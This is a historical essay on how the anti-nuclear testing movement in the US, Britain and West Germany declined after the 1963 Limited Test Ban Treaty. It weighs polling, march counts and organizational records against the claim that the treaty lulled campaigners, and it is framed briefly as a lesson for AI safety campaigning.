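# The decline of the anti-nuclear movement after the 1963 test ban, and what it implies for AI safety campaigning

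## Fallout, the campaign against testing and the treaty of 1963

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but remained free to test underground. The treaty followed almost a decade of public protest in many countries, much of it about fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. Over the next fifteen years, the protest faded in the United States while the two superpowers kept developing nuclear weapons. One interpretation, called the "lulling claim" here, is that the treaty relieved public pressure without reducing the nuclear danger. This claim is relevant to any campaign that might win part of what it asks for, including present-day campaigns for limits on artificial intelligence.

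### How fallout reaches people

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, works in two stages. First, a fission explosion splits atoms of uranium or plutonium. This explosion then forces atoms of heavy hydrogen together, and their fusion releases far more energy than fission alone. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute explained in American Scientist (2006) how the radioactive debris spreads. The fireball vaporizes everything inside it and rises, drawing up soil or water. As it cools, winds carry the debris away. Large particles come down within a few hundred kilometers, but small ones can travel around the world. The biggest explosions push debris into the stratosphere, 10 kilometers up or more, where it may stay for years before settling fairly evenly over the globe.

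That delay determines which radioactive substances matter far from a test site. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so very little of it survives a year in the stratosphere. Strontium-90 takes about 30 years to lose half, so almost all of it is still radioactive when it reaches the ground.

Strontium is also chemically similar to calcium, so it follows calcium through the food chain and into bone. Around 1960 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a St. Louis citizens' group, explained the route to parents in a booklet called *Baby Tooth Survey*. Rain and snow bring strontium-90 down to the soil, plants absorb it, cows eat the plants, and it passes into their milk along with the calcium. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet. Children's growing bones and teeth then took up the strontium-90.

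### The Bikini test

Few people outside the weapons programs knew much of this before 1954. On March 1 of that year, the United States set off a thermonuclear device, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT). The actual explosion was 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The device stood on an islet in a coral reef, and the blast vaporized ten million tons of coral, sand and water, by the Archive's figures. The Soviet Union's largest test, in 1961, was more than three times as powerful but produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the surface.

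About five hours after the Bravo explosion, a radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, many of the inhabitants took it for snow and played in it. American forces did not evacuate them until two days after the test. The powder had already reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 miles east of the test site and 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked out. Its 23 crew members took two weeks to get home. *American Scientist* gives their external doses as 1.7 to 6 gray. A dose of 4 gray received at once kills almost half of those exposed. One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated.

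The Eisenhower administration had wanted to keep words like "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, but the boat's return to port made that impossible. Japan's fishing industry suffered because buyers worried about contaminated tuna. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. America's senior military officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected the idea within weeks. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation.

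### The scientists' warnings and the baby teeth

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the American weapons program, told the public that fallout was harmless or nearly so. Independent scientists increasingly disputed this. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that geneticists agreed that any dose of radiation, however small, can cause some mutations. A parent who never felt ill might therefore pass damage on to children and grandchildren. Sarah Robey argues in *The Atomic American* (2017), a history of citizenship in the early nuclear age, that findings like this one turned nuclear policy into a personal matter of family health. In 1957 the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already held would lead to a million early deaths and to serious mental or physical defects in 200,000 newborn children (Lawrence Wittner, Foreign Policy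 In Focus, 2023).

Later research supports part of this. Decades of studies of medical patients and of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found more cancer, but not the inherited damage that people feared most in the 1950s. National Cancer Institute scientists estimated that iodine-131 from tests in Nevada would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. They expected external radiation from all fallout to cause another 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal, in a population that would develop about 60 million cancers anyway. Other estimates are much higher. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) cites a calculation by the economist Keith Meyers of at least 395,000 excess American deaths between 1951 and 1973. The estimates vary widely, but none of them supports the official assurances of the time.

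The biologist Barry Commoner and other scientists and citizens founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis in the spring of 1958. Its stated purpose was to give the public accurate information about radiation. More than half of its 185 charter members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies collect children's milk teeth and measure the strontium-90 in them. The committee began doing this in December, under the direction of the physician Louise Reiss. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, children's television programs appealed for teeth, and each donor got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The committee collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960 and had more than 300,000 by the end of the decade.

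Teeth suited the purpose because a finished tooth crown keeps a permanent record of the strontium that went into it. The chemist who measured them, Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, put the relation as a simple proportion:

C_T = K × C_D

Here C_T is the amount of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the tooth crown, C_D is the same ratio in the diet, and K is a constant for each kind of tooth, so the ratio in the tooth was proportional to the ratio in the diet. For bottle-fed babies, whose diet was essentially milk, K was 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars.

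Reiss published the first results in late 1961, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. She had found 0.188 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the incisors of bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951. The figure for those born three years later was 0.588, more than three times as much. Levels kept rising, and Rosenthal eventually recorded a peak of 10.6 in incisors, around the end of 1963.

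The teeth proved that children were absorbing debris from weapons tests, but not that it made anyone ill. Years later, Rosenthal still called the biological effects of such levels unknown. Proof of exposure was enough for the campaign. The organizers had meant from the start to link their research to a political movement, as Alvarez and Mangano note with approval, and President Kennedy's science adviser received the results and discussed them with the president.

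### The organizations and their two worries

The main American test ban organization was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. A few veteran peace activists conceived it in 1957 and recruited two cochairmen, Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body. SANE worked mainly through publicity and lobbying (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). It announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. A later advertisement showed the country's best-known pediatrician frowning down at a small girl over the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960 thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a SANE rally, where the speakers ranged from a former Republican presidential candidate to the socialist Norman Thomas. Five thousand of them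 then marched with Thomas to the United Nations.

The Student Peace Union, formed in Chicago in 1959, campaigned on campuses and within a few years was drawing hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Women Strike for Peace began on November 1, 1961, when women in dozens of American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate against testing and the arms race. Its members generally spoke as mothers, and contaminated milk was one of their main themes. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, went further than SANE by asking the British government to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its best-known protest was the Easter march between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Japan and West Germany also had large movements.

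People had two worries about nuclear weapons. Fallout was already a health hazard in peacetime, and every new test added to it. The arms race might also end in a war that would kill millions of people. Speakers at the Madison Square Garden rally called for an end to the arms race, and the novels and films of the period, above all *On the Beach*, dealt far more with nuclear war and its aftermath than with contaminated milk. A ban on all tests appealed to people with either worry because it would stop the fallout and make new weapons much harder to develop. Robey notes that supporters knew a ban could not rule out a nuclear war, but pressed for it as the most urgent step because it would deal with the immediate problem.

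The campaign drew broad support because it combined fear of fallout with fear of nuclear war. But a government could address the fear of fallout by moving its tests underground, where most of the debris would stay, while doing little to reduce the danger of war.

### From the moratorium to the treaty

By 1958 public feeling was influencing the White House. Wittner's article quotes President Eisenhower telling scientists from the weapons program that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms." His secretary of state warned him that the political losses from further testing would outweigh slight military gains. Private remarks like these are better evidence of the campaign's influence than its organizers' recollections. The Soviet Union increased the pressure at the end of March 1958 by announcing a halt to its tests. That summer, experts meeting in Geneva concluded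 that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear explosions above a fairly small size. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries stopped after a last rush of tests in September and October.

This informal halt, the testing moratorium, lasted from late 1958 until 1961. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted it to continue. Meanwhile the three governments negotiated in Geneva for a comprehensive test ban, which would cover all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. The talks stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of an early agreement.

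On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count more than 200 tests by the two countries in 1961 and 1962. Fallout from the tests reached St. Louis, where strontium-90 in milk rose to its highest monthly average in June 1963.

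In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for several days the two countries came close to war. The Cuban missile crisis left both Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, more interested in an agreement. In November Cousins, still cochairman of SANE, asked Kennedy at the White House whether it would help if he spoke to Khrushchev, and Kennedy said yes. Over the following months Cousins went back and forth between the two men, trying to persuade Khrushchev that Kennedy was sincere and urging Kennedy to make a new public approach to the Soviet Union. Kennedy did so in June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington, part of which Cousins wrote. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

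Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives Cousins a large share of the credit. Burr and Montford put more weight on secret messages among Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and on Kennedy's concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, which had little to do with fallout. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to hold back China. It seems safest to treat the campaign as one of several causes. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, calls its role "crucial" in producing the political pressure for a ban, a narrower claim than saying it produced the treaty.

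The negotiators in Moscow that July set aside the comprehensive ban. The United States had suggested a ban limited to three environments as early as 1959, and Khrushchev, who had refused it until late that spring, now accepted. The negotiators agreed on a text within the month, and the three governments signed it on August 5, 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permitted them underground. More than a hundred other countries later signed. France and China did not, and together they carried out more than 70 further atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

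The treaty still needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. The Joint Chiefs supported it once the White House had accepted their conditions on future testing. Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, testified in August about the buildup of fallout in human bodies. Many parents wrote to their senators. Commoner later said that the parents' knowledge impressed the senators more than their fear did, since the parents "knew how to spell" strontium-90 and could explain why it was dangerous. But Commoner was not neutral, and the administration was also running a large campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, and Kennedy completed the ratification in early October.

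The public welcomed the treaty warmly, often hoping for more than its terms provided. The *New York Times* ran a banner headline calling the agreement a "Major Step toward Easing Tension." David Lawrence, a conservative columnist, observed that "euphoria" had become the word of the day. I. F. Stone, a left-wing journalist known for skepticism, wrote, "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again." According to Boyer, many people saw the treaty as the start of a process that would eventually free the world of nuclear weapons.

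### The lulling claim in four premises

What followed disappointed them. Boyer describes a "sudden fading" of the nuclear weapons issue after September 1963, while both superpowers pressed on with new weapons and became expert at testing them underground. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty made this easier, since it turned underground testing into a routine event. Wittner agrees that popular pressure to halt testing declined once fallout had stopped being a major public concern. He still regards the treaty as a turning point for the better, because it eased relations between the superpowers and showed that further agreements were possible. So a historian can accept one part of the lulling claim and reject another. It contains four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

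1. **Activism fell.** After 1963 the test ban movement lost members, organizations, events and money, and the public paid much less attention to nuclear weapons.
2. **The treaty caused the fall.** People left the campaign because the treaty had removed the fallout, or because they believed it had put the arms race on the way to a solution. Without the treaty, many of them would have stayed.
3. **The danger did not fall.** The risk of nuclear war, and the harm such a war would do, remained about as great after 1963 as before, or grew.
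4. **Continued pressure would have won more.** Had the movement kept its strength, it could have obtained something the treaty left out, such as a comprehensive test ban or real limits on the weapons themselves.

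## How far concern and activism fell

The premise that activism fell after 1963 covers several different changes, and the evidence makes more sense if we separate belief (what people hold to be true or right), salience (how prominent the issue is in their minds) and mobilization (what they do about it, such as joining, marching or giving money). People can believe that a nuclear war is likely and would be catastrophic but hardly ever think about it, or think about it every day and never join an organization. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the whole postwar period in similar terms, saying that public concern about nuclear weapons has existed ever since Hiroshima but has been especially salient during three waves of protest, the second of which peaked in the early 1960s.

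Even when a movement is strong, most people who share its views may not act on them. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments on American attitudes. It found that in the early 1980s, when a new protest movement was at its height, most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war came and supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but did nothing beyond stating these views in polls. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), which drew on more than 500 opinion surveys, reported that fewer than one American in ten had ever taken part in a mass demonstration. A movement that relies on so few people can lose most of its active members without any visible change in national polls.

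### What Americans believed

Fiske concluded that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed "remarkably little" in the four decades since Hiroshima. From 1946 on, between 63 and 79 percent thought that any major war would become nuclear. People's descriptions of such a war in 1982 interviews resembled those from 1954, with more about ruined cities than about injured people. Support for a mutual freeze was 77 percent in the 1980s, and she describes it as steady since 1945. But the share of people who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s.

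Most of these comparisons are between the 1950s and the early 1980s, both periods of heavy news coverage, and beliefs could have dipped in between. Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, a report for the federal civil defense agency, partly fills the gap. He converted Americans' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war into an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means an even chance. The index was 0.456 in 1963, 0.423 in 1964, 0.432 in 1966, 0.415 in 1972 and 0.469 in 1978. Until 1966 people gave a rating from 0 to 10, and from 1972 they chose among five answers between "very unlikely" and "very likely," so small differences between the earlier and later figures mean little. But the first three surveys, which cover the periods before and after the treaty, used the same scale. On that scale, the index fell by about 0.03 between 1963 and 1964 and had recovered slightly by 1966.

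Answers to a Gallup question about world war swung much more. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints the results. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, 53 percent of Americans thought a world war likely within five years. That share had fallen to 24 percent by April 1963, but was back up to 34 percent in June 1965. The share expecting a world war within a year rose from 5 percent in April 1963 to 21 percent in March 1966, although Gallup changed the wording slightly. Expectations of war therefore fell steeply before the treaty and rose after it. Most of the fall probably reflected relief that the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully.

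The two series differ on how steady opinion was, perhaps because answers to a yes-or-no question with a short deadline shift more with the latest crisis. But neither shows Americans losing their belief in the danger in the two or three years after 1963, when the organized movement was shrinking. The later years are harder to judge because Smith's run of the five-year question ends in 1965 and Nehnevajsa has only one survey between 1966 and 1978. The thin record may itself reflect declining interest, since Fiske found that the number of surveys on nuclear war rose and fell with public attention to it.

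### How much attention they paid

The best-known evidence that nuclear war lost prominence as an issue comes from Boyer's 1984 article. He writes that 64 percent of Americans listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and soon afterwards the subject dropped off the list altogether.

They probably come from two different questions. Boyer's footnote cites both Gallup's collected polls and a 1971 book, *Hopes and Fears of the American People*. The two sources are easy to confuse because Gallup's pollsters also gathered the book's data, as Time's *A Different Fourth* reported when the book appeared. Gallup's regular question was "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" The book's title suggests questions like those the psychologist Hadley Cantril had used in 14 countries around 1960.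 According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*, his interviewers asked people an open question about their fears and worries for their country's future. A person might fear nuclear war most in the long run and still name unemployment or civil rights as the most important problem today.

Smith's tables for the regular Gallup question show the mismatch fairly clearly. In nine polls between June and October 1960, all foreign subjects together accounted for 46 to 60 percent of the answers, so it is hard to see how war alone could have reached 64 percent on the same question a year earlier. Even in November 1962, a few weeks after the missile crisis, only 24 percent of Americans named the threat of war itself. Another 31 percent named Cuba and 7 percent named Russia. If the 16 percent for 1965 came from this question, the fairest comparison is with that 24 percent plus some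 of the answers about Cuba. That would still be a real fall, but much smaller than three quarters.

The meaning of the lower figure also depends on its date, which Boyer gives as 1965 and some other accounts give as 1964. In June 1964, all foreign subjects together made up only 20 percent of answers, the lowest level in Smith's table. By July 1965, with American troops fighting in Vietnam, they were back at 56 percent. If the 16 percent figure for war is from 1964, war made up most of Americans' limited concern about foreign affairs, but if it is from 1965, other foreign problems had largely displaced it.

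In Smith's series, foreign subjects fell from 72 percent of answers in November 1962 to 61 percent in December and 28 percent by March 1964. The table has no readings between those last two dates, a period that included the end of the Cuban alarm, the speech at American University, the treaty and Kennedy's assassination, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Mentions of Cuba stayed above 20 percent through March 1963 but were down to 3 percent by September, so at least part of the decline was under way before the Senate voted on the treaty.

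Two surveys show how salient nuclear war was in ordinary times before the treaty. In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, gave people a list of eight issues and asked which was the most important. The danger of a world war came second with 24 percent, behind communism in the United States with 31 percent. Fallout shelters got less than 2 percent. In the spring of 1962 the center had also asked residents of small Illinois towns what had been on their minds during the past week. About 28 percent said the atomic bomb or fallout, and the figure jumped to 65 percent during the missile crisis. These towns were not a national sample, but the pattern fits Graham's conclusion from his much larger collection that public attention to such issues comes in short bursts.

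Answers also depended on whether the pollster raised the subject. When Gallup asked in about 1961 whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, 30 percent spoke of a general dread and 11 percent said they found it hard to plan for the future. Because the question mentioned these fears, the answers are better evidence of feelings people already had than of how often they thought about the subject.

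Polls therefore support a decline in salience, though from a lower starting point than Boyer's 64 percent suggests. His evidence from the press and popular culture is less affected by problems of wording. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons surged in 1954 and dropped steeply after 1963. Science-fiction stories about nuclear war multiplied from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s, then also became much rarer. Novels, films and television programs on the theme dwindled to a few. The change reached the cinema late because films take time to make. *Dr. Strangelove* and the film of *Fail-Safe* both came out in 1964, although the novel *Fail-Safe* had appeared in 1962. What editors and producers put out is only an indirect measure of what the public is thinking about, but it does reflect what they expect people to pay for.

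Contemporaries noticed the change quickly. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the mood had changed since the peace movements and disarmament studies of a year earlier. In 1965 the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* complained of "lethargy." Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, observed in 1967 that the public seemed to care little whether the country built a missile defense system. A sociologist who studied student attitudes in 1973 called the atom bomb "a dead issue." In 1976 Cousins, the former cochairman of SANE, said that hardly anyone still talked about nuclear stockpiles as the world's main problem.

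The unanimity of these laments, which Boyer finds striking, may be somewhat less impressive than it looks, because many of the writers were campaigners or arms control specialists who moved in circles where everyone had been discussing the bomb a few years earlier. Graham found that opinion among the politically active minority, less than a tenth of the public, changes fairly quickly with media coverage and intellectual fashion, and that political leaders usually mistake it for the opinion of the whole public. The laments are good evidence about that minority, which supplied much of the movement's leadership, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

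Among the wider public, awareness faded slowly once an issue left the front pages, and Graham gives several examples of it falling by a few percentage points over months or years. Over longer periods the losses could be large. In one case, the number of people who remembered the location of their local public fallout shelter fell by 53 percent in 17 years. Some nuclear fear remained, and when a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States on the evening of November 9, 1965, many people concluded that a nuclear war had begun. In the introduction to his 1998 collection, Boyer described the decline more mildly than he had in 1984. He wrote that the nation's open engagement with the nuclear threat had "somewhat diminished" after the treaty without disappearing, and pointed to popular books on Bible prophecy, where atomic war remained a favorite subject.

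### The American organizations

The clearest fall in the United States was in organized activity. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, less than a year after the treaty was signed. The organization then disbanded. Boyer relies partly on a letter he received in 1983, so the exact number may be misremembered, but the group certainly dissolved. He writes that other test ban and disarmament organizations also collapsed or dropped out of public view.

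SANE lasted longer, but by 1969, when it dropped the word "nuclear" from its name, the Vietnam War had taken over much of its work. Wittner writes in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* that nuclear disarmament organizations generally "dwindled in size and changed their focus" from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. An organization that takes up another cause may keep its office, its mailing list and many of its members while doing much less about nuclear weapons, so counting the organizations that survived would understate how much activity on this issue had fallen.

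Some activity continued. In 1965 a New York conference on peace drew more than two thousand people, who heard Pauling and other veterans of the test ban campaign. But apart from the 1969 protests against missile defense, Boyer finds little sign of the broad public involvement seen before 1963.

### Marches in Britain and elsewhere

Outside the United States the timing was different. CND's march between London and Aldermaston had become a model for other countries, and by 1962 campaigners were marching at Easter in much of the Western world. *Where to from Aldermaston?* (Martin, 1962), published in the British weekly *New Statesman* just after that year's march, listed 30,000 people in Copenhagen, a dozen marches in the United States, and others in Canada, Italy, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and New Zealand. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (Wittner, 1998) gives totals of an estimated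 200,000 people in 44 marches across 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and half a million marchers in 20 countries in 1964, the year after the test ban.

At Easter 1964, almost eight months after the three governments signed the treaty, two and a half times as many people marched worldwide as had marched before it. In the same season, 25 students attended the Student Peace Union's last convention. Organizers and sympathetic observers tend to count crowds generously, and the march total must combine estimates of very uneven quality from 20 countries. Even so, the counts seem unlikely to be wrong enough to hide a decline.

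West Germany contributed much of the growth. Nehring, a historian of the British and West German movements, puts attendance at the final rally of the West German Easter march at about 23,000 in 1961. By 1964, more than 100,000 people took part across the country. The first figure covers one rally and the second a whole national campaign, so participation probably grew less than fourfold, but it kept growing after the treaty.

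The pattern was different in Britain, where attendance at CND's annual march grew until 1960 and then, by Nehring's estimates, fell in 1961. CND says about 4,000 people set out from London on the first march in 1958 and about 8,000 reached Aldermaston, when the organizers had expected perhaps 300. The Morning Star counts more than 450 local groups by 1960. In 1959 and 1960 the march ended in London, where CND claims 20,000 people at the final rally the first year and up to 100,000 the second. Nehring's estimates for those years are similar, at 20,000 to 25,000 and 60,000 to 100,000, but he gives only 40,000 to 50,000 for 1961.

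| Easter | Britain | West Germany | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | about 8,000 at Aldermaston | – | – |
| 1959 | 20,000–25,000 at final rally | – | – |
| 1960 | 60,000–100,000 at final rally | – | – |
| 1961 | 40,000–50,000 at final rally | about 23,000 at final rally | – |
| 1962 | – | – | 200,000 in 13 countries |
| 1964 | – | more than 100,000 nationwide | 500,000 in 20 countries |

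It is less certain that 1960 was the peak. Wittner writes in Peace Magazine that the Aldermaston marches drew as many as 150,000 people at their height, but he doesn't name the year. That is more than Nehring allows for any march up to 1961, so it suggests either a peak in 1962 or a more generous count. Martin's description of the 1962 march, with a silent demonstration filling three sides of Grosvenor Square, does not suggest a campaign in obvious trouble. Plonka also dates the decline in CND's popularity from 1962, though in a student poster that is a weak source by itself.

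Membership figures cannot show when CND's decline began because, according to Plonka, CND did not officially register members until 1967. Taylor's detailed history of the British movement, which drew on more than twenty of its leading figures, probably offers the most considered judgment. It treats 1958 to 1960 as the years of CND's "formation and advance" and 1961 to 1965 as those of its "problems and decline." Whether the decline began in 1961 or 1962, it began before the treaty of August 1963, so the treaty may have deepened it but could not have started it.

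Changes in public opinion explain the movement's later collapse abroad no better than they explain its collapse in the United States. Wittner's *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* reports that early in 1963 people who favored abolishing nuclear weapons far outnumbered those who did not in four Western European countries. The ratio was 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany, 48 to 1 in France and 96 to 1 in Italy. Britain had the lowest ratio but one of the largest movements, while France, where opinion was far more lopsided, went on testing in the atmosphere for another decade. Within a few years the campaign had almost vanished in these countries too, although majorities this large could have shrunk a great deal and still left far more supporters than any movement could enroll.

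The first premise of the lulling claim is true, but concern and activism fell unevenly and at different times. In the United States, organized protest and public attention had dropped sharply by the spring of 1964, while belief that nuclear war was a real possibility stayed about the same. In Britain, the decline began one or two years before the treaty. In West Germany, and in Wittner's worldwide count, the marches were still growing in 1964 and collapsed later in the decade. An explanation based on the treaty alone has to account for these differences, because the end of American, Soviet and British atmospheric testing reduced fallout in all these countries at the same time.

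## How a partial agreement can weaken a campaign

If the treaty did cause part of the American decline, it could have done so in several ways. Some supporters may have left because they had what they wanted. Others may have wanted more but believed that the danger was shrinking or that governments were now dealing with it. Some may simply have thought less about nuclear weapons once the tests moved underground. The word "lulled", in its ordinary sense, describes supporters who misjudged the danger but not those who left satisfied.

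### When part of a coalition has won

The social movement scholar David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World*, an essay on the history of antinuclear protest, that large movements form around demands simple enough to fit on a placard. People can support the same demand for different reasons. Meyer gives the example of the later campaign against antiballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming missiles. Some organizers wanted to preserve the deterrent value of offensive missiles, while others hoped that stopping antiballistic missiles would be a step toward ending the arms race. "Stop testing" similarly appealed both to people afraid of fallout and to people afraid of war.

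Student leaders chose such demands deliberately. Todd Gitlin's *Student Political Action, 1960-1963* (1963) quotes the minutes of a Student Peace Union planning meeting in August 1960. One proposal was to call for "unilateral initiatives," limited steps, such as stopping bomb tests, that the United States could take alone in the hope of a Soviet response. Its supporters argued that the word "initiative" would attract many people who would never consider unilateral disarmament. One speaker said the group had to choose between a small radical membership and a broad one. Others feared that a vague position would drive away the organization's most dedicated people and turn it into a "good-will-but-no-action type of group." The meeting voted down an amendment for unilateral nuclear disarmament and adopted the softer position. In the quoted minutes, nobody asks what the new members would do if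 the tests stopped.

Gitlin also gives a rough idea of how far sympathizers outnumbered active members. He had helped lead Tocsin, a Harvard peace group that held a "walk" in December 1960 to call for progress in the test ban talks. The walk raised Tocsin's active membership to about 60, but at least 1,000 students were willing to wear blue armbands in support. He thought campus peace groups then often attacked symptoms of the arms race, such as testing and civil defense, and paid little attention to its political and economic causes. People who joined because of one of these symptoms might have had little reason to stay once it eased.

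Fallout was one of the main reasons such people had joined. Students for a Democratic Society (1963), a left-wing student group that had just made Gitlin its president, wrote in its manifesto that year that some of the middle class, especially university people and other professionals, were breaking out of the apathy of the 1950s. It attributed this largely to the threat of nuclear war and the effects of fallout.

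A hypothetical example shows how a ban on visible tests could affect a coalition like this. Suppose an organization has 100 supporters who each pay $10 a year, and its office costs $600 a year to run. Sixty supporters care mainly about fallout and 40 mainly about the arms race. The government then agrees to test only underground. Suppose 45 of the 60 leave because their children's milk is now safe, and 15 stay because they have made friends in the group or have come to worry about the arms race too. The other 40 have not got what they wanted, but suppose 10 of them also leave because they believe governments have made a start and will finish the job. The remaining 45 supporters pay $450 a year, which is $150 less than the office costs.

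| Main concern | Before the ban | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Arms race | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| All supporters | 100 | 55 | 45 |

The organization's income falls from $1,000 to $450, so it can no longer pay for its office. Two thirds of the people who stay care mainly about the arms race, compared with two fifths before, and the group will probably seem more radical to newcomers. But only 10 of the 55 people who leave have any misplaced hope, and if those 10 had stayed, the income would still be only $550. A campaign can therefore collapse even if almost everyone in it understands the agreement. All 100 people might also still tell pollsters that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, as Americans did after 1963.

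The 45 satisfied supporters leave because they got what they wanted, and they would also have left after a comprehensive test ban, since that would have ended the fallout too. The agreement being partial matters to the other 40, who lose most of their allies before gaining anything themselves. But a campaign about the arms race alone would never have attracted those allies, and in the example the 40 keep 15 of them.

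Gitlin, Meyer and Boyer don't count how many real supporters held each view, so the proportions could have been quite different. The best direct evidence that the treaty reduced participation in the campaign comes from Gitlin, who wrote to members of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) a few months later, in December 1963. He told them in the *SDS Bulletin* (1963) that the test ban and the growth of the civil rights movement seemed "virtually" to have halted the peace demonstrations of recent years, and that the old peace issues played no significant part in SDS's own discussions. Some local work continued, and the University of Rhode Island chapter still had a peace committee and was preparing a table of literature. Gitlin was well placed to know what was happening on campuses, and he was writing at the time rather than from memory decades later. But he didn't say how much each of the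 two causes contributed, or whether the demonstrators had stopped because they were satisfied, reassured or busy with something else.

The remaining campaigners could in principle have rallied people behind a comprehensive ban. But that demand was harder to turn into a slogan in 1963 than "stop testing" had been in 1958, because the governments' main public disagreement was over how many inspections each side would allow. Meyer observes that popular campaigns often falter when they have to work out the details of a large demand, and that citizen movements are poorly suited to supervising complicated negotiations.

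### The appearance of progress

Boyer gives several reasons for the decline, starting with "the perception of diminished risk." In his view, the treaties of the period did not halt the arms race, but the appearance of progress made it easier for people to put the subject out of their minds. Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave an early version of this explanation in the magazine in January 1964. He blamed the change in the public mood on the easing of the conflict over Cuba, the test ban treaty and "vague signs of rapprochement" with the Soviet Union. He did not try to separate the treaty's effect from the other two.

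Critics later charged that arms control was cosmetic. Jerome Spingarn, a former adviser to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in 1974 that observers were using the word "cosmetics" for treaties that dealt grandly with trivial matters and helped statesmen at home. Boyer connects the remark to President Nixon's 1972 trip to Moscow, a few months before an election, to sign the first agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defenses. Samuel Day, Rabinowitch's successor at the *Bulletin*, wrote in 1975 that the "elaborate staging" of negotiations had "doubtless" persuaded many people that the threat was diminishing. Both men were writing more than ten years after the test ban, at the end of a long series of treaties, and Day's "doubtless" suggests he was inferring public opinion rather than measuring it. Their remarks are decent evidence that arms control specialists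 had become disillusioned by the mid-1970s, but they reveal little about why people stopped marching in 1963.

Boyer concedes that the relief was partly reasonable. He suggests that people's fear depends both on the size and nature of the arsenals and on how likely they think governments are to use them. Relations between the superpowers improved after 1963, so someone could sensibly have become less afraid of war even as the arsenals grew. Boyer does not seem to have been reassured by the treaties himself. In the introduction to his later collection, he recalls the late 1960s and 1970s as an "uneasy interlude" in which the arsenals seemed to grow despite treaties "that were supposed to be reassuring."

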